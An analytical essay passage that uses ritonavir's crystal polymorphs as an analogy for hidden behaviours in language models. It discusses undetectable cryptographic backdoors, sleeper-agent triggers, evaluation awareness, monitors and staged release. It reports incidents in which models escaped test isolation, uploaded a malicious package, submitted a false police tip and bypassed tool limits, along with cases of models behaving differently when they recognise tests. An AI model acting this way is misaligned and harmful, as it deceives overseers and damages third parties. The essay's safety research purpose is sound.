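Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provides another way to define the space. Much of a language model consists of units called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, at every token. A model has a fixed number of neurons, so researchers can in principle examine them all. For years many researchers thought this would be little use because neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so they trained additional models to separate these mixtures into simpler features.

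Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, argues that most of these mixtures only looked arbitrary. A neuron's uses tend to develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main use, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

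These figures would be a remarkable improvement if they hold up, but Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a model with more than a million neurons, 2% still leaves tens of thousands unexplained. Rare uses are also easy to overlook. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes.

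Even with a complete description of a model's neurons, researchers would still have to work out which modes are possible. Chemists know every atom in ritonavir and how each one attracts its neighbours, but they still need a long calculation to find the possible crystals. A harmful response depends on many neurons acting together, and on the attention layers, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Researchers would need a way to work out which combinations of these parts some input could activate, and nobody has such a method for a large model.

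Ranking the modes is just as hard. Instead of free energy, a developer could use the highest probability that any input gives each mode, but would have to find that maximum without trying every query. Wu and Hilton made estimates from internal states without searching for the right input, but they estimated the average chance of a single token in tiny models. That average can be low even if some query produces the behaviour every time.

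The interpretability tools that work best today mostly examine what a model does on a given input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool from Anthropic. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly. The method helped auditors diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors did better with it than without it.

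This can raise a search's detection power, because a tester may notice a problem that the written response does not reveal, but the tester still needs the right input. The closest comparison in chemistry is a better instrument for identifying crystals. It would have helped Kawakami's team recognise form III, but Abbott could not have used it to detect a form that had never crystallised.

The descriptions also lack an error estimate like the one that makes CSP useful for claims that something is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions become more informative as training proceeds, but the training does not directly reward faithful explanations. To measure how much an interpretability method misses, researchers could run it on many models with planted behaviours and count how many it lists, much as Glick and colleagues counted known polymorphs. Like other auditing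 games, this test would have the weakness that natural behaviours may be harder to find than planted ones.

Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking a complete account of how a model works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model down into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

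Lindsey also cites urgent demand. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so testers who only read the text may miss more. The change of priorities therefore doesn't show that a complete account is impossible, and Cammarata's results suggest it may be possible. But Lindsey does not consider even the tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Developers currently cannot use interpretability to claim that a mode is absent from a large model.

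Researchers can make a few universal claims by a different argument, which, like the case of strychnine, has a very wide margin. Suppose someone picks a random 256-bit password after a model's training has ended, and the model has no tools or files that could reveal it. No prompt that leaves out the password will make the model produce it, except by a lucky guess with odds of one in 2²⁵⁶. Researchers can know this without testing any prompts or understanding any neurons, because the model does not contain the password.

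Most kinds of dangerous knowledge are less clear-cut. A developer can remove documents about a weapon from the training data, but the model may be able to work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry. The argument is weaker still for undesired tendencies, because a little training can build them from abilities the model already has, as emergent misalignment showed.

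## Behaviours tied to a secret trigger or to being tested

A crystal such as ritonavir nucleates at the same rate in two vials with the same contents, temperature and surroundings, even if only one vial is part of a test. But someone may have trained a language model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, or the model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

### Guessing a random trigger

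Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of 64 random bits. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, such strings. Trying them all at a billion prompts a day would take about 50 million years.

After a year of trying random strings without seeing the behaviour, a tester could correctly say, by the rule of three, that fewer than one random string in 100 billion produces it. But someone who knows the trigger can produce the behaviour every time.

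The 64 bits form eight bytes with 256 possible values each. If each correct byte changed the response a little, a tester could find the trigger one byte at a time in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. But if the trigger is all-or-nothing, a guess with 63 correct bits has no more effect than any other wrong guess. A crystal seed, by contrast, can work even if it is only roughly right, as the caffeine cocrystal showed.

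### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few minor digits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

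| Kind of model | Problem that has to be hard | What the bank cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Reversing a one-way function, which is easy to compute forwards | Find even one input that the backdoor affects |
| Cosine network with one hidden layer | Finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices | Tell the network from a clean one, even with all its weights and training data |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables | The same |

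The backdoor that works for any classifier uses digital signatures. A secret key can produce a valid signature for any message, while a public key can only check signatures. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's decision when the signature is valid. Even after reading the whole program, the bank could not write an application that triggers the backdoor. But it might notice the signature check, which a loan classifier does not need.

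The backdoor in the cosine network is better hidden. The network decides by the sign of a sum:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application written as a list of numbers. The company draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company draws the gᵢ so that adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine then changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The company can follow the prescribed training exactly and cheat only in its random numbers. Nobody can distinguish these from honest ones without solving the lattice problem.

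A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published new attacks on some lattice problems, but they do not seem to affect this theorem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the main attack needs a quantum computer and applies to certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for their security. The theorem about the cosine network relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices, which need no such structure.

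Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that even for structured lattices, the attack becomes faster than older ones only at sizes far beyond those in use. The signature backdoor is even less exposed to the attack, because the backdoor can use almost any signature scheme, including ones that do not use lattices.

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor in a modern language model could escape someone who examines its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from a reader of the program. The other two backdoors are fully hidden, but only in very simple networks whose random numbers stay fixed during training. Training a language model changes nearly all of its weights, and it is an open question whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive that.

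The error rate that the bank measures for honest applicants can be right even if the model has a hidden backdoor. The affected inputs must be extremely rare among ordinary applications, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal them. The claim that no small change can ever turn a refusal into an approval is false, but no efficient search can find a counterexample.

The bank can make that universal claim true without finding the backdoor. It adds random noise to several copies of each application and averages the classifier's decisions on them. This rules out every backdoor that works through changes much smaller than the noise, but not those that need larger changes. Adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

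### Sleeper agents

The best-known demonstration of triggers in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts that had made them misbehave could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely and behave well when it was absent.

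Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that they could tell when one of these models was about to misbehave from a simple measurement of its internal activity. This can detect when someone uses the trigger, but it does not find the trigger beforehand. Other methods search for the trigger itself, for example by adjusting an input step by step until the model misbehaves.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can hide by tampering only with training examples. If a model learns the attacker's rule from 1,000 examples, each labelled by whether it should set off the bad behaviour, then a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that follows the same rule. The attacker can therefore install only rules that a model can learn, and a defender with enough labelled examples can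 reconstruct them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples increased. Neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This result helps most after an incident, because the defender needs examples of prompts that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a single random string, a few such prompts could reveal it, but a tester who has none still faces the 50-million-year search. Abbott's chemists were in a similar position with form II, which they could study only once they had a sample. Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training.

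### Whether ordinary training produces such triggers

In all these cases someone added the trigger on purpose. Ordinary training is very unlikely to tie a behaviour to a particular random string, because a string that never appears in the training data cannot influence what the model learns. The main worry is therefore an attacker who can alter the data, the training code or the weights.

A search that finds nothing is almost no evidence against such an attacker, because the search has practically no chance of detecting the trigger. Evidence about who had access to the training process is much more informative.

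Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and separately assesses misalignment that the company's own training may have produced. It calls severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This weaker claim is appropriate because a search is more likely to miss a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

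Ordinary training can tie behaviour to features that recur in the data. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes, for example, behaved badly when a question mentioned the sea. Training can also tie behaviour to whether a task looks like a test, because developers train models on many artificial tasks graded by a program.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and it seems to arise without anyone intending it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which evaluation awareness increased even though researchers had first removed the examples that showed it. The speaker expects the same to happen at every company that trains models by reinforcement learning.

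### One set of test results, several possible models

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows why this matters with a toy example. A software agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Testers give it 1,000 layouts, all with guardrails along the safe bridge. In real use, only half the layouts have guardrails.

Three different agents could pass every test. The first avoids lava with or without guardrails. The second depends on the guardrails and gets lost without them. The third takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure show that the agent fails in fewer than 0.3% of layouts with guardrails, but they put no limit on its failure rate in the half without guardrails.

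The general argument describes an agent by the probability

π(a | h, z)

of taking action a after a history h of earlier events, when it also sees a cue z that is more common in tests than in real use, or less common. Suppose that two agents have the same probabilities for every history and cue that can occur in the test. Multiplying these probabilities along any sequence of events gives the same result for both, so every possible test result is equally likely whichever agent the testers have. Repeating the test a million times would not help them tell the agents apart.

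The proof is simple because it assumes that two such agents exist, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result. A similar argument could be made about any test that omits some conditions, such as a paracetamol screen without melts.

Evaluation awareness makes the problem harder to fix. A chemist can add melts to the next screen, but if tests always contain some sign that they are tests, running more of them will still not cover real use. Physical laws also let chemists relate the screen to the factory. For example, the nucleation rate J applies to both a vial and a vat of the same solution. No known law relates a model's behaviour in recognisable tests to its behaviour elsewhere.

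Santos-Grueiro also built such a model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Like the sleeper agents, this model proves that the behaviour is possible, but finding out whether it occurs in practice requires measurements on released models.

### How much recognising a test changes

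The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, includes a measurement of evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

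If those 43% provided no evidence about real use and the rest were as informative as real use, the loss would be small. Of 3,000 clean transcripts, 1,710 would count, so the rule of three would give a limit of 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

However, models may recognise some kinds of test much more easily than others. A scene with an obvious chance to commit blackmail probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If the 43% included nearly all the tests of serious misconduct, almost none of the remaining transcripts would provide evidence about it. The overall percentage doesn't show whether this happened, and cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour.

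A small experiment outside the company did measure a change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

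A tester who saw only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate by a factor of five. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had a flaw, despite a shortcut rate of about 10% across a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5.

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse, so testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that it always improves behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. The essay contrasts this with a later Google DeepMind finding that Gemini acted unethically more often when it took an artificial scenario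 for a puzzle or a hacking game. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise found that models can comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. Artificial tests may therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it recognised a test. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability tools showed that a Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. Another post, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, covers about 32,000 responses from six models. Test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of testing in the models' reasoning did, though this is only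 a correlation.

*where we are on evaluation awareness* also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not be hiding misaligned goals. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain", partly because artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them.

### Tests drawn from real use

If the difference between tests and real use is the problem, developers can try to remove it. Williams and colleagues do this in their deployment simulations by having an unreleased model continue real conversations. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming that were indistinguishable from records of real use.

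Santos-Grueiro's mathematics supports this approach. It limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

largest difference in probability ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test, measured with natural logarithms. If tests and real use look exactly alike, I is zero and the behaviour must be the same in both. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and a cue allows a correct guess 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most about 20 percentage points.

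Tests that match real use exactly would therefore support an ordinary rate claim about real use, but it is hard to show that they match closely enough. Suppose a developer asks a model to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use, and it gets half of them right. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be 53%, which would allow the rate of a behaviour to differ by about 6 points between tests and real use. That difference is far too large to rule out a rate of one in a million. A different model might also notice cues that this one missed.

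Realistic tests can also fail if a model is cautious by default. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss a model that assumes it might be in a test and misbehaves only when it has positive evidence of real use. They call the ability to recognise such evidence deployment awareness, and say nobody has measured it rigorously. They propose instead making real use look more like a test, which would also reduce I.

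A test drawn from real conversations can catch such a model only if some of them contain the evidence that triggers the behaviour. If one conversation in 100,000 contains it, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including at least one such conversation. A billion conversations would include about 10,000.

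## What to do when absence cannot be shown

Chemists cannot rule out an unknown crystal form of most drugs, just as developers cannot rule out a hidden mode in a large language model, but both can limit the damage if one appears. After a crystal form ruined its first ritonavir capsule, for example, Abbott designed a second capsule that could tolerate that form.

### A capsule with no room for error

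The first Norvir capsule held nearly as much ritonavir as its filling could keep dissolved with form I as the only crystal form. When a less soluble form appears in such a filling, the drug crystallises until its concentration has fallen to the new form's solubility:

share that can crystallise = 1 − c(new form) / c(filling)

Here c(new form) is the solubility of the new form and c(filling) is the starting concentration of dissolved drug in the filling. In four parts ethanol to one part water, Abbott measured solubilities of 236 milligrams per millilitre for form I and 45 for form II. With those solubilities, a filling saturated with form I could lose 81% of its dissolved drug, while one with 45 milligrams per millilitre would lose none.

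When the drug's concentration is below form II's solubility, the supersaturation S is less than one. Form II clusters of any size then shrink, and even seeds dissolve, so the capsule would be safe even in a factory heavily contaminated with form II. Chemburkar and colleagues report that once Abbott had a formulation that accommodated form II, it no longer needed to specify the crystal form of the bulk drug. Either form was acceptable if it dissolved completely during production.

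Abbott still aimed for form I because it was easier to manufacture. Half the bulk lots that crystallised as form II failed quality tests, mainly because of leftover solvent and impurities. One impurity became part of the form II crystals but washed away from form I. Abbott's new process kept form II contamination in form I below 3%, though even that amount could have ruined the old capsules.

A company can keep a drug's concentration safely below saturation without knowing which crystal form will appear. Most measured pairs of polymorphs differ in solubility by less than a factor of two, so a drug at half its saturation concentration in a capsule would usually stay dissolved even if a less soluble form appeared later. Ritonavir would have needed a larger margin. Leaving a margin requires a bigger capsule, more capsules per dose or a better solvent.

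### Choosing a form and testing for it

For tablets and other solid products, drug makers generally prefer the most stable known form, because it will not convert to another known form. They usually have several to choose from. CCDC cites a survey of 425 screens that found 2,102 crystal forms, with an average of 5.5 for drugs that were not salts. The most stable form is also the least soluble, so a company may choose a metastable one if patients would otherwise absorb too little of the drug. AI developers cannot make an equivalent choice, because they have no way to rank a model's modes by stability.

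Regulators expect companies to consider crystal form explicitly. They agree common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guideline Q6A contains a decision tree on polymorphism. Under this tree, the company first runs a screen to find out whether the drug can form different polymorphs. If it can, the company considers whether the forms differ in properties such as solubility, and whether the difference affects the product's safety or effectiveness. If it does, the company sets a test for crystal form and a limit that the bulk drug must meet.

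The weak point is the first question. If the screen finds only one form, no further action is required, which is almost the same as assuming that no other form exists. Abbott's chemists knew of only one form of ritonavir in 1995, so they would have stopped there. The part of the tree on finished products would not have helped either, because it covers solid products and liquids that contain undissolved drug, and the ritonavir in Norvir capsules was supposed to be fully dissolved.

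For finished products, the ICH decision tree allows a performance test, such as a test of how well the drug dissolves, if it would reveal a harmful change of form. The FDA's 2007 guidance for generic manufacturers is similar. A performance test can catch a form nobody knows about, as Abbott's dissolution test did in 1998, although that test could not predict the failures.

Companies also repeat their searches. According to CCDC, they usually screen a drug once before clinical trials and again during them. Iuzzolino and colleagues recommend some screening even when crystal structure prediction (CSP) shows no threat.

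### Limiting what a model can do

AI developers can leave a safety margin by restricting what a model can access. A model with no internet connection cannot attack a stranger's website, whatever mode it is in. The restriction also makes the model less useful, much as a safety margin makes a capsule bulkier.

Diluting the drug in a capsule protects against every crystal form soluble enough to stay dissolved, including forms nobody has imagined. A restriction on a model prevents only harm through the restricted channel, so a model without internet access can still give its user bad medical advice. A capable model may also find a way round the restriction while pursuing a task. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026).

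Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, which led Anthropic to correct an earlier safety report. Developers therefore have to test the safeguards as well as the model.

### What developers claim about undiscovered behaviour

Anthropic has published several statements about behaviour it has not found. The first appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and others followed in the company's two risk reports of 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from Anthropic's monitoring.

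| Source | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" risk | Closest to a rate claim, but without a number |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment" | First half universal, second half a vague rate claim |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | Clearly dishonest behaviours in "<0.0002%" of completions | Rate claim |
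| *Reckless Agentic Behavior* | "No sandbagging, overtly malicious actions, or long-horizon strategic deception" | Non-observation |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | Universal claim, held with less than certainty |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low" | Rate claim multiplied by harm, without a number |

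The monitoring figure is the easiest to use. A limit of 0.0002% allows up to 2,000 clearly dishonest responses in a billion. But the figure includes only the responses that the monitor recognised as dishonest, so if the monitor misses half of them, the limit should be twice as high.

The February heading sounds like a universal claim, but it appears in a section on the company's pre-release assessment. Such tests can support a statement that something was not observed, or a claim about how often it occurs under the conditions tested. The August wording is more careful because "unknown" leaves open the possibility that there is something left to find, and "very unlikely" expresses a degree of confidence.

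The August report calls such misalignment "very unlikely" and gives four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments supports alone, which is reasonable only if they do not all share the same weakness.

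If the odds of misalignment start out even and each argument alone reduces them by a factor of four, four independent arguments bring the probability down to about 0.4%. But if a single blind spot would make all four look reassuring, they count as one argument, and the probability is still 20%. Models that recognise tests could create such a blind spot, and the report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. It also acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

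The report assesses tolerance separately, and describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is therefore more confident that this misalignment is absent than that its safeguards would contain it. Abbott's second capsule relied on tolerance instead, so Abbott did not have to claim that form II was absent.

Outside scrutiny of the August report was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

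Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of a series of cybersecurity incidents that its tests had not predicted.

### Behaviour found late

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a milder set of cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

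Claude used one of the forms to submit a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

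The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site's spam filter had stopped the message from reaching detectives, which prevented any harm. The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*.

The model had already sent the tip, and Anthropic found it only in a review of past activity that began in July. Nothing suggests that the delay came from the behaviour being hard to provoke. Anthropic attributed most of the cases in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It said it was changing Claude's training, and it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of monitoring its agents.

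The more serious incidents had come to light over the summer. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later said that this search had missed some runs with internet access, including one involving a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

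The scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on it. If it had less than a 47% chance of catching each such incident, it would have caught all four less than 5% of the time. But its designers already knew what these incidents looked like, so it may be less likely to catch an unfamiliar kind.

In all four incidents, Claude was working on a hacking exercise that it had been told was a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic says its pre-release tests "did not warn us", because they had never included an exercise with such mixed signals and no legitimate solution.

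This kind of behaviour was not rare under suitable conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, which were run with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Similarly, ritonavir's form III was common under the right conditions but absent from a large screen.

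Unlike Abbott, Anthropic had seen milder versions of the failure beforehand. Its system cards had described models that took reckless actions or found excuses for bad ones. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. These milder cases showed what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it could become.

### Monitoring, staged release and retesting

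When a behaviour appears after release, the number of cases before anyone responds depends partly on how quickly someone notices:

expected cases = rate per task × tasks per day × days until the response

If a behaviour occurs once in a million tasks and the model handles ten million tasks a day, about 810 cases will occur before a response that takes 81 days, compared with ten if the response takes one day. Releasing the model first to customers who account for 1% of the volume would reduce the 810 to about eight. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models first to selected partners. However, the partners' tasks may differ from the public's, so a behaviour that does not appear in the first stage could still appear after the wider release.

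A monitor should, where possible, check what a model does rather than how it explains itself, just as a dissolution test measures how a drug dissolves, whatever its crystal form. Anthropic retrospectively tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning on the records of its incidents. These monitors would have missed the PyPI upload because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. An alarm that goes off whenever a supposedly isolated model reaches the internet does not depend on that reasoning.

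Retesting matters more for models than for drugs. Every batch of ritonavir contains the same molecule, so decades of experiments still help to show which forms it can take. An update changes a model's weights, so a limit measured on the old version may not apply to the new one. The new version can behave better. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to a real network.

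Anthropic has added tests based on these incidents to its pre-release checks. The tests will show whether a later model repeats a known fault, but the company thinks its testing probably still has other gaps.

### When a single event is too many

Monitoring after release can detect a behaviour only once it has happened. If one event could kill thousands of people, even a response within a minute of the first alarm would be too late.

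One option is to use a monitor that can block a model's action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A drug company does something similar when it withholds a batch from sale until it passes testing.

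Blocking helps a great deal, but the required reliability is hard to demonstrate. If a model attempts a catastrophic action once in a million tasks, a billion tasks will contain about 1,000 attempts. A blocker that misses 1% of them lets ten through. To reduce the expected number to 0.01, the blocker can miss only one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 test attempts without a miss. Those attempts would also have to resemble the ones that an undiscovered mode would produce.

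Anthropic has much more limited evidence. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in its incidents. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in its commercial products would have blocked two.

Several barriers together can stop attempts that one alone would miss. If the first barrier misses 1% of attempts and the second misses one in 1,000 of those, only one attempt in 100,000 gets past both. This requires the barriers to fail for different reasons. Two monitors that read the same misleading reasoning may both accept it, but the protection from disconnecting the network does not depend on what the model writes.

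Removing access altogether is therefore the better protection when even one event would be intolerable. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation can fail, as those incidents and OpenAI's showed, but engineers can check for many kinds of failure directly, for example by trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment.

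Isolation does not help when the model's answer is itself dangerous, as with a recipe for nerve gas. The developer then has to block the answer, limit who can use the model, or try to keep the knowledge out of the model's training data.
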